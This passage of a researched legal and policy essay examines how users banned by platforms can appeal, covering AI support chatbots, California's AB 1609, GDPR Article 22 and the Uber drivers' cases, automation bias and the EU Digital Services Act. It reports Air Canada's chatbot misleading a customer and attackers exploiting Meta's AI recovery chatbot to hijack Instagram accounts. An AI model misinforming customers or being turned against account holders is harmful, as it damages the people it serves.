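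The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were unusually good for the customer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and he could calculate his loss from the difference between two fares. Someone who misses an appeal deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date would have to put a price on ten years of photos, and might no longer be able to open the chat. Still, it is hard to see why a company should be less responsible for a chatbot's false statement about an appeal than for one about a fare.

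### How cases get lost between the AI and the staff

One common fault is an incomplete record. Suppose, as an illustration, that each transfer preserves the decisive fact in a case 90% of the time. Abdelkader Boudih dealt with nine support agents at AWS. Over the eight transfers between them, the chance that the fact reaches the last agent would be

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

Records can also contradict each other. In October 2026 an Italian painter complained that he had lost his professional Meta accounts "despite contradictory reinstatement email" (Koebler, 2026, *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems*). If the complaint is accurate, one part of Meta had recorded the accounts as restored while another kept them closed, and an employee who read only the first record would have seen no problem to fix.

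A complete record helps the customer only if the employee can act on it. Air Canada's representative knew the chatbot had misled Moffatt but still didn't pay him. The representative may have lacked the authority to pay or chosen not to. Either way, the airline assigned a person to the case without giving Moffatt a real chance of a different outcome.

Software can also close a case before anyone has dealt with it, as Meta's chatbot did when Jasmine Ault reached her limit on support interactions. Such a limit makes sense for someone who sends the same complaint 50 times, but it should count only complaints that somebody has answered.

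The remaining fault is that the AI and the employee each treat the other as the decider. The AI passes on a recommendation, and the employee approves it as if it were already a decision. No public case proves that this has happened, since only the company's internal logs would show it. The closest documented example involves two institutions. The police referred Mark, the father who had photographed his son for a doctor, back to Google, which refused him again.

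People who can't get help from support increasingly turn to journalists, sometimes on an AI's advice. Koebler, who works for the technology news site 404 Media, asked people who had sent him AI-written requests for help how they had found him. All who replied had followed a chatbot's recommendation. One was a Russian who had lost 13 years of photos and videos with his Instagram account. ChatGPT gave him Koebler's address and wrote the email. Publicity helped Camille Hanson and Joshua Khane, but a newsroom that gets dozens of these messages can investigate only a few. It also has no more access to Meta's records than the user does.

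### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term for a person who is mistakenly blamed after an accident for an automated system's behaviour, despite having had little control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

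Elish studied accidents, but the idea fits appeals well. A company might announce that people make the final decision on every ban, then give each reviewer half a minute, a cropped image and the software's recommendation. When a ban turns out to be wrong, the company can blame human error. The reviewer approved the ban, but managers chose the time limit and what the reviewer could see. Support staff are in a similar position when a chatbot passes them an angry customer and a decision they can't change.

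Air Canada tried the reverse, blaming the software. That would have been worse for Moffatt, because a chatbot has no money and nobody can sue it. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), an essay from the newsletter of ACM SIGAI, a professional association for AI researchers, argues that law and regulation are unprepared for AI agents. These agents already delete databases, advise patients and draft legal documents, where mistakes "cannot simply be taken back". A vacuum and a crumple zone can coexist in one company, when the employee who handled the case gets a reprimand and the customer still has nobody to claim from.

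### When support makes recovery too easy

A support agent with more power to restore accounts would have helped many of the people in these cases, but it would also help thieves. Meta told Instagram users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that between 17 April and 31 May a bug in its account recovery system may have let outsiders reset their passwords and access their accounts. The attackers used Meta's AI support chatbot. About 34,000 accounts were affected, and attackers broke into roughly 20,000 of them, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026).

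Meta blamed the checks around its account-recovery chatbot, not the AI model. A better model would not have fixed a missing check. A human agent could have made the same mistake, but probably not thousands of times in six weeks. Europa Press' *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026) reports that attackers also changed the usernames of 3,500 accounts, which let anyone register the old names. Meta can't easily return a name that another account now uses, so some owners may have lost theirs permanently.

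Meta turned off the recovery tool and kept its other AI support. Its spokesman said AI support had contributed to a one-year rise of 30% in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts. That figure may well be right, but readers can't judge whether the programme was worth the risk without knowing how many people the 30% represents.

Microsoft, by contrast, barred its support staff from reversing a hacker's changes to Khane's account. But lifting a ban is usually safer than changing an account's email address or password, because it restores access only to whoever held the login before the ban. The exception is an account that a hacker already controls, as in Athenia Rodney's case, where the company also has to work out who the owner is. A company could therefore give its support staff much more power to lift bans than to change login details.

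### California's 15-minute rule

California's governor signed AB 1609, a law on customer service chatbots, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A legislative analysis of the bill describes chatbots that misunderstand complex problems, give scripted answers and get caught in loops while customers wait. An earlier California law already required food delivery companies to connect customers promptly with a person when automation can't resolve a complaint, according to Customer Experience Dive.

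GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives the full text of the law, which covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue in the United States. These businesses may not present a chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, so a company of that size would break the law by using an unlabelled chatbot called "Sam". During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. The business must then make a good faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer a specific appointment within one business day. After that, it must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

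Rick Chavez Zbur, the bill's author, originally wanted a five-minute limit. Lobbyists at one point asked for an hour, according to GovTech. A business coalition objected to an earlier version of the bill in CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter which said the bill would impose significant costs and affect service quality. The objection about quality has some force because a company that must answer quickly may hire more staff with less training and authority.

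The law gives companies considerable leeway. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, and businesses don't have to add any channel they aren't already offering on 1 January 2027. A company without telephone support can continue without it if customers can promptly reach a person some other way. Hospitals, credit reporting agencies and some telecommunications and water services are exempt. Although many customers will need help during an emergency or information technology outage, a company that can't comply because of one is also exempt.

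The definition of "services" matters most for banned users, because it excludes services with a free option.

| Who needs help | Does the law cover them? |
|---|---|
| Californian with a free Instagram or Gmail account | Probably not, because the service is free |
| Californian who pays for Meta Verified or extra online storage | Unclear: they pay, but for an upgrade to a service with a free option |
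| Californian who bought goods or a paid-only subscription from a large company | Yes |
| Company whose cloud account is closed | No: a customer must be a natural person |
| Anyone whose account address is outside California | No |

The free-service exclusion seems to leave out most users of social networks, which is odd because the law's definition of an online platform expressly includes those networks. If a company argued that a person it had banned was no longer a customer under the law's phrase "prospective and existing customers", a court would probably disagree, since someone asking for an account back is at least a prospective customer.

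Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a customer can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. If a prosecutor proved 100 violations, the most a company could owe would be

$5,000 + 99 × $10,000 = $995,000,

or about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. A company that follows "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" has met the good faith test, so prosecutors will probably pursue companies that make people impossible to reach and ignore those that take 20 minutes on a busy day.

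### Can the person reverse the decision?

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support on the company's behalf. It doesn't require that person to see the reason for a decision or have authority to change it. A company could comply by having a contractor read the refusal to a banned customer after a 14-minute wait.

California's privacy regulator has adopted another set of rules that takes effect for existing systems on the same day and is much stricter about what a human must be able to do. These rules cover automated decision-making technology, meaning technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Under them, a company can't claim human involvement merely because an employee approved the result. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority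 to change the decision.

People affected by a covered decision generally have a right to be notified, to have the system's reasoning explained, and to opt out of the automated process. A company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. That would be the right standard for a permanent ban, but the rules apply only to "significant" decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A ban from Instagram or Google Drive doesn't normally qualify, even if it ruins someone's business. Refusing someone a bank account counts as a decision about financial services, but much of the data banks hold falls outside these rules because of federal financial privacy law.

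If lawmakers had used the same definition of a human in AB 1609, every front-line agent would have needed the power to reverse every decision. That would be expensive, and the Instagram takeovers show that it could be dangerous. A cheaper version would let the first agent handle simple requests but require them to pass a disputed ban, by a fixed date, to someone with the authority to reverse it.

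### Contracts and Section 230

A banned user's other claims mostly depend on the contract. Platforms' terms usually let the company close an account for breaking the rules, and many let the company decide whether the user broke them. A user can argue that the company broke its own terms or used its discretion in bad faith. Even if that argument succeeds, Meta's terms for Facebook cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Some other companies require arbitration instead of a lawsuit. A free speech claim doesn't help either, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

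Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, is another obstacle. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have held that choosing what to remove is part of publishing, so the law also protects many decisions to ban a user. In 2021 a California appeals court used it to reject a contract claim by Meghan Murphy, a Canadian writer whom Twitter had permanently banned. A separate provision protects companies that act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable.

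Section 230 protects a company less when the company makes a specific promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the law protected Yahoo's failure to remove fake profiles of a woman, but let her pursue a claim based on an employee's alleged promise to have them taken down. By the same reasoning, a user might have a claim if a support agent wrote "we will restore your account by Friday" and the company didn't. If the agent was an AI, *Moffatt* would support holding the company to what the AI wrote, though an American court doesn't have to follow a Canadian tribunal. A saved copy of the conversation would help the user prove what was promised.

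Suing can work even when the legal argument is weak, because a company lawyer who has to answer the claim will probably ask somebody to look at the account. Ault paid for support and did not get that. Engadget reported in 2024 on five people who had sued Meta in small claims courts over lost accounts, three of whom got at least one account back. Five cases found by a journalist are too few to estimate anyone's chances.

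### Spain's deadline for an answer

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, from December 2025, covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications, and gives them a year to adapt. They can't rely on automated systems alone and must connect customers to a person on request. They must also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average, compared with California's 15 minutes, and give customers a reference number and a written record of their complaint.

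Spain also gives companies a deadline for resolving complaints, generally 15 working days, or five for a wrongful charge. California's law limits only the wait for a person and the time on hold, so a case can stay open indefinitely even if the customer reaches someone quickly.

Spain's deadline of 15 working days, or about three weeks, would at least have helped users such as Mark get an answer on time, if the law applied to their accounts. It isn't clear whether someone with a free social media account counts as a customer under the law. A company can also meet the deadline by refusing the request, and even an answer on time may come too late if the company has already purged the account.

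## European data protection law and the Uber drivers' cases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people whether or not they pay for a service, so it covers users of free social networks, whom California's chatbot law probably leaves out. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Much of what is known about how it applies to closed accounts comes from disputes between Uber and its drivers, who lose income when they lose an account.

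### What Article 22 requires

The text in the DPO Centre's *Article 22* sets three conditions, all of which must be met. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based "solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a "similarly significant" way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to assess or predict someone's behaviour.

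Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rule by having someone simply approve whatever the software decides. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in three situations: when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, and when the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

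Sarra argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020) that the right to contest is more than the right to human intervention. Camille Hanson, for example, could hardly have contested a fraud accusation that named no post or message, even if a Meta employee had reviewed her account.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only gives people a right to object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) point out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer has far-reaching consequences. If people only had a right to object, a company could automate every ban until the user objected, and users who didn't know that software had banned them would never object. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice settled the question by ruling that Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, and that nobody has to invoke it.

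### Why two employees weren't enough

Uber told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because they had committed fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the company called its decision final, with no possibility of reactivation. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

Uber argued that its software only produced the fraud signals, which specialist employees then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before the company closed an account permanently. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

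Other drivers did better the same year. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court relied on Article 22 to annul their dismissals and ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week. But Uber did not appear in court, so the court had no evidence from the company about human review. The order is therefore weak support for anyone whose claim the company contests.

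On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the March ruling on this point. It found that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, the chambers of a London barrister who assisted the drivers' side. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers personally before closing their accounts. The court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' involvement made a real difference, not that nobody had looked at the cases.

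Under this reasoning, the number of reviewers hardly matters, because two employees who see the same fraud score and no statement from the driver will usually agree. The company must also prove that its review was meaningful, which is fair because only the company has the records. Meta refused Jasmine Ault's appeal within minutes. If it had to defend that refusal under the same test, stating that its staff make the final decisions would not be enough.

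The case concerned the drivers' requests for the personal data behind their deactivations (WageIndicator, *April 2023*), so they won an explanation but did not get their accounts back. Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information that was relevant to explaining the decision (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber still had not given two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, the information it owed them. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the penalty would grow by €4,000 a day. At that rate, €584,000 represents 146 days of delay. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to answer. Most of the banned users in other cases lacked that leverage, and the drivers needed two rounds of litigation to get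 it.

### A fine of €825 million

In 2020 a French human rights group complained to France's data protection regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch regulator took over the case and fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. Sterling writes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR.

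The decision covers deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. The systems also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's summary, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. According to the decision, Uber also did not tell drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, but it has appealed and no court has yet given a final ruling.

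Uber told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that temporary ones were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count covers only one year out of five and excludes drivers whom Uber blocked for suspected fraud. The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover rather than from each driver's loss.

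If the courts uphold the decision, a company that automatically suspends accounts while a person investigates would need one of the three exceptions, and a quick route to a human reviewer, for the suspension as well as for the final ban. A suspension is much better than a purge, but the regulator treated even temporary suspensions as significant because drivers couldn't earn money during them.

None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A separate Dutch collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips.

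### When a score counts as the decision

Many companies buy a score or warning from someone else and then make the formal decision themselves. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how its scores work, but refused to disclose what had gone into hers. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

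The EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself a "decision" if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would claim that it hadn't decided anything.

The same gap can exist inside one company if software assigns a risk score and employees nearly always follow it. *SCHUFA* is less certain to apply there, because a court could ask whether the employees' review was meaningful, as the Amsterdam court did. The ruling is more likely to help users when a platform disables their accounts because of a warning from an outside fraud-detection service. They could then demand an explanation from that service too.

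The court defined that explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to know how the system had actually used her personal data to reach the result. It could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome. A formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, and neither would a description of every technical step.

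In Hanson's case, Meta might have had to write something like "Without the message of 3 March, we would not have disabled your account." This example is invented, but she could have answered such an explanation. Meta might object that such explanations help fraudsters avoid detection. The court's solution is for the company to give the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who weighs its secrecy against the user's rights. A national law can't exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

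### Applying the tests to a banned user

Hanson is a useful example because she ran her business from Portugal, where the GDPR applies. Meta's ban was clearly a decision, but the answers to the other questions are less certain.

| Test | Uber drivers | Hanson | A user with a small private account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated? | Yes, according to the appeal court and the Dutch regulator | Unknown without Meta's records | Unknown without the platform's records |
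| Significant effect? | Yes, lost income | Very likely, for the same reason | Uncertain |
| Does an exception apply? | No, according to the regulator | Meta could rely on its contract with her | The platform could rely on its contract |
| Human intervention? | Symbolic at best | One refused appeal, then "You cannot request another review" | Often one appeal, sometimes refused in minutes |

A Dutch case suggests that a platform's restriction can have a significant effect even if the account stays open. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X, formerly Twitter, which had made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find. He used the account for work, which helped him show that the effect was significant. Permanently banning someone who uses an account for work is more serious than making the account harder to find.

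Someone who used Instagram only to share family pictures would have a harder case. A court might find that losing contacts and ten years of photos affects a person as much as being refused a small loan. Or it might decide that the user can simply open a new account. A false accusation of child exploitation could decide the case in the user's favour, because it is serious even for someone with 20 followers.

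The contract exception is the platform's best defence. TikTok could argue that it can't offer its service without automatically removing about 6 million suspected underage accounts a month. This argument is better for blocking an account at once than for making the ban permanent. Even if the exception allows the platform to automate the ban, the user is entitled to human intervention, so the platform can't automate the appeal.

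The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. If an employee made a genuine decision, even a bad one, the user would have to rely on the GDPR's general right to a copy of their data and on other laws, including the EU's rules for online platforms.

### Stopping a purge and claiming damages

Article 18 of the GDPR is more useful than Article 22 for preserving an account's data during a dispute, because Article 22 does not require the company to keep it. Article 18 lets people ask a company to store their personal data without otherwise using it, for example when the company no longer needs the data but the person needs it for a legal claim. A banned user in the EU could therefore ask the platform to restrict its use of the data instead of deleting it, and request a copy at the same time. The company normally has a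 month to respond, so it helps to send the request at once and mention any known deletion date. Article 18 can't bring back data that the company has already purged, and the company might refuse to keep material that is illegal to hold.

Article 82 entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a person must prove harm as well as a breach, but that the harm doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. A driver who normally earns €600 a week and is wrongly suspended for three weeks could claim €1,800 in lost income, less any expenses saved. The driver would also have to show that the breach caused the loss, and may recover nothing if Uber would have lawfully suspended the account anyway.

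Lost photos are harder to value. In 2024, Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be enough for people who had merely lost control of their data in a leak of Facebook users' details. Losing the only pictures of a dead parent is a different and worse harm, but there is no settled scale of compensation for it.

People can sue in the country where they live or complain to a regulator, which is free but can be slow. In 2023 and 2024, the Dutch regulator fined Uber over other parts of the French drivers' 2020 complaint, but it did not rule on the automated deactivations until 2026. A banned user's data would probably not survive that long.

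### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who work through apps, avoids many of these uncertainties. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The company can't avoid this requirement by relying on a contract or the worker's consent. It must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the company must send a precise written answer within two weeks. It must correct a decision that violated the worker's rights, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible.

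The directive also tries to prevent symbolic review. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the company may not punish them for doing so. A driver could still be without income until the two-week deadline, though a court would take much longer.

The strongest evidence that workers need these rules comes from outside the EU. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, were later cleared. However, people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part.

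EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, which did not include Lithuania. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Unions fear that some countries will use the new law to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

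The EU can seek fines against countries that missed the deadline, but that doesn't help a driver who loses an account today. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company before their country has adopted it. Most workers in the other 23 countries must therefore rely on Article 22 and existing national law. Social media users don't benefit from the directive unless a platform organises their work.

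### Proposed changes to Article 22 and the UK's new rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticises the proposal for moving away from a general ban on solely automated decisions. The proposal would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision, so platforms would no longer have to show that human decisions were impractical. Users would keep their right to human intervention.

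The member states seem less keen on this change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text had apparently dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Lexie White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists changes on AI training, cookies and security incidents but none to Article 22. This is consistent with EDRi's finding but does not prove that the October text leaves the article unchanged.

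A European Parliament draft report in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that lawmakers had proposed earlier, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to adopt its position in February, after which the two sides can negotiate. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

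The UK has already replaced its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026. Companies can now generally make significant decisions by software alone without relying on one of the three exceptions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Companies must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

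This may change little for a banned user in Britain, because a platform would probably have relied on its contract before, and the user would have had similar rights. The greater danger is that the Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. If they set a low standard, a platform could avoid the safeguards by having employees glance at each ban.

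### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

All these laws rely on a person with enough authority noticing when the software is wrong. The experimental evidence that reviewers notice such errors is mixed, and the results depend heavily on what the reviewer knows.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, in a 1999 flight simulation with students. Participants with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to point out, while those without an aid noticed 97% of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

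Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

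Reviewing a mammogram isn't the same as reviewing a ban, but the numbers give a rough idea of how much could go wrong. In the made-up example of an accurate detector, a platform wrongly banned 299,700 people. If all of them appealed and human reviewers caught 46% of the mistakes, about 162,000 would stay banned.

Reviewers do better when they have information that the software lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding the system could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's report and other records, so they could see when a score didn't fit the case.

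A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were already better than the AI. An appeal can give a human reviewer that advantage if it adds evidence such as a doctor's letter or proof of a hacked login, but looking again at the same flagged picture usually doesn't.

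### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy unreliable software, put an employee in charge of checking it, and answer every criticism by saying that a human decides. When something goes wrong, the employee takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

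Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for software at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

His argument is convincing about employees who approve a stream of bans, since they have little time and the same evidence as the software, but it is less convincing about appeals. A user who appeals can supply context that the software lacked, such as why Mark had photographed his son, which even a better image classifier could not work out. Without the right to a human reviewer, such users would have nobody to explain this to. The Uber drivers also used that right to show that a human review had been merely symbolic, which they could not have done if the law had required no human involvement.

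Google's reviewers refused Mark even after he sent them the police report, so new evidence isn't enough if the reviewer won't act on it. Green's demand for proof would help, and a company could meet it by publishing the results of test appeals from accounts it knows are innocent.

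## Appeals under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022 to regulate online services, has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Article 22 of the GDPR helps a banned user only if software alone made the decision and the effect was significant, but the DSA sets neither condition. It protects users in the EU wherever the company is based, including Camille Hanson, who was running her business from Portugal when Meta banned her for alleged fraud in March 2026.

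The Act gives someone in her position four steps.

| Step | Time limit | Cost to the user | Can it force the platform to restore the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | No later than the day the ban starts | None | No |
| Complaint to the platform (Article 20) | At least six months to file; no fixed deadline for the answer | None | No, the platform decides |
| Out-of-court dispute body (Article 21) | 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes | Free or a nominal fee | No |
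| Court | Open at any stage, within national time limits | Court fees and perhaps a lawyer | Yes |

### Reasons on the day of the ban

Under the adopted text of the Digital Services Act, published by the Council of the EU, a statement of reasons must name the rule and explain why the user's content broke it. It must also give the "facts and circumstances relied on", disclose any use of automation, and explain how to appeal. It must be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively.

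Meta's notice to Hanson named a rule but did not identify any post or message as breaking it. That seems to fall short of Article 17. Meta could reply that the Act only requires reasons to be as precise as is "reasonably possible", and that more detail would help fraudsters.

Companies don't have to give a statement of reasons when they act against "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. The exception doesn't cover an innocent user whom software has mistaken for a spammer, but a company that has made this mistake probably won't tell the user why it acted.

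Article 17 also applies only when a company acts because information the user provided is illegal or breaks its terms. This clearly covers a ban over a post, but may not cover a closure over an unpaid bill, a failed identity check or an odd pattern of logins. Instagram suspended the No Kings accounts over their "reading" activity, and a platform could argue that users don't provide any information by reading a page.

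### The complaint to the platform

The six-month period for complaints starts on the day the platform informs the user of its decision. The platform must reverse the ban "without undue delay" if the complaint shows that the content was allowed or that the user's conduct doesn't justify the penalty. The second ground could help people whose accounts were hacked. A European in Athenia Rodney's position, for example, could accept that someone had posted abuse material from her account and still argue that her own conduct didn't justify a ban.

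Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". This could mean that an employee must consider each complaint, but a platform might prefer to read it as allowing employees to supervise a system that handles thousands of complaints and look at only some of them. The Act doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who imposed the ban, or to give the complaint any minimum amount of attention.

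The platform must then explain its decision and tell the user about the remaining options. Meta told Hanson that she couldn't request another review. That may have been true of Meta's own process, but she could still have gone to a dispute body or a court.

Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file "manifestly unfounded" ones, meaning complaints that a layperson could see were baseless. The platform must first warn the person and assess the individual case, and it must limit the suspension to a reasonable period.

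Platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after first warning them. But this rule doesn't give every user a right to a warning before a ban. Platforms can impose other penalties under their own terms, including stricter ones for serious crimes such as sharing child sexual abuse material.

### A text box and three files

Until recently, the Article 20 complaint process apparently did not work properly at Meta. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the Act, opened proceedings against the company in April 2024. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Because users apparently could not add an explanation or supporting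 evidence to an appeal (EUbusiness), an innocent user could only ask Meta to review the same material again.

heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reported that Commission officials had received "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, and that one official gave the difficulty of appealing a blocked Facebook page as an example. RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* reported that Meta denied breaking the Act. If the Commission had confirmed its findings, it could have fined Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

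On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box where users can explain their complaint and will let them attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Accepting commitments lets the Commission settle a case without finding that the company broke the law, but it can fine Meta if Meta doesn't keep them.

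The change is modest but valuable. With three files, a parent could send a doctor's letter, and the owner of a hacked account the login warnings. But Meta has until the end of March 2027 to provide a text box, more than three years after the Act began to apply to the company. It is also unclear whether the new form will cover every account ban, because the Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) describes it as a tool for people whose posts Meta has removed or demoted. Article 20 covers accounts in the same way as posts, so excluding account bans would be hard to defend.

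### Small platforms and cloud storage

The rules on complaints and dispute bodies exempt small companies, which the EU defines as having fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. These companies must still give users a statement of reasons. The exemption spares a hobby forum from setting up an appeals process, but its members can lose years of posts with no formal way to object.

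Cloud storage is a more important gap. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to "online platforms", which store what users upload and spread it to the public. The Act's introductory text excludes cloud services where public sharing is only a minor feature. A service such as Google Drive, OneDrive or iCloud therefore generally has to give a banned user reasons, but doesn't have to offer a free complaint process or access to a dispute body. Email and private messaging don't count as online platforms either.

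Article 20 may cover only some of the services tied to a single account. Suppose Google closes the account of a father in Spain over a photo he took for a doctor, and he loses a YouTube channel, his Drive files and his Gmail address. He can appeal the loss of the channel under Article 20, but probably not the loss of the files or the address, which are likely to matter much more to him. If he won, Google would find it awkward to admit the mistake on YouTube and keep the rest closed, but the Act wouldn't clearly require it to reopen everything.

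### Appeals Centre Europe

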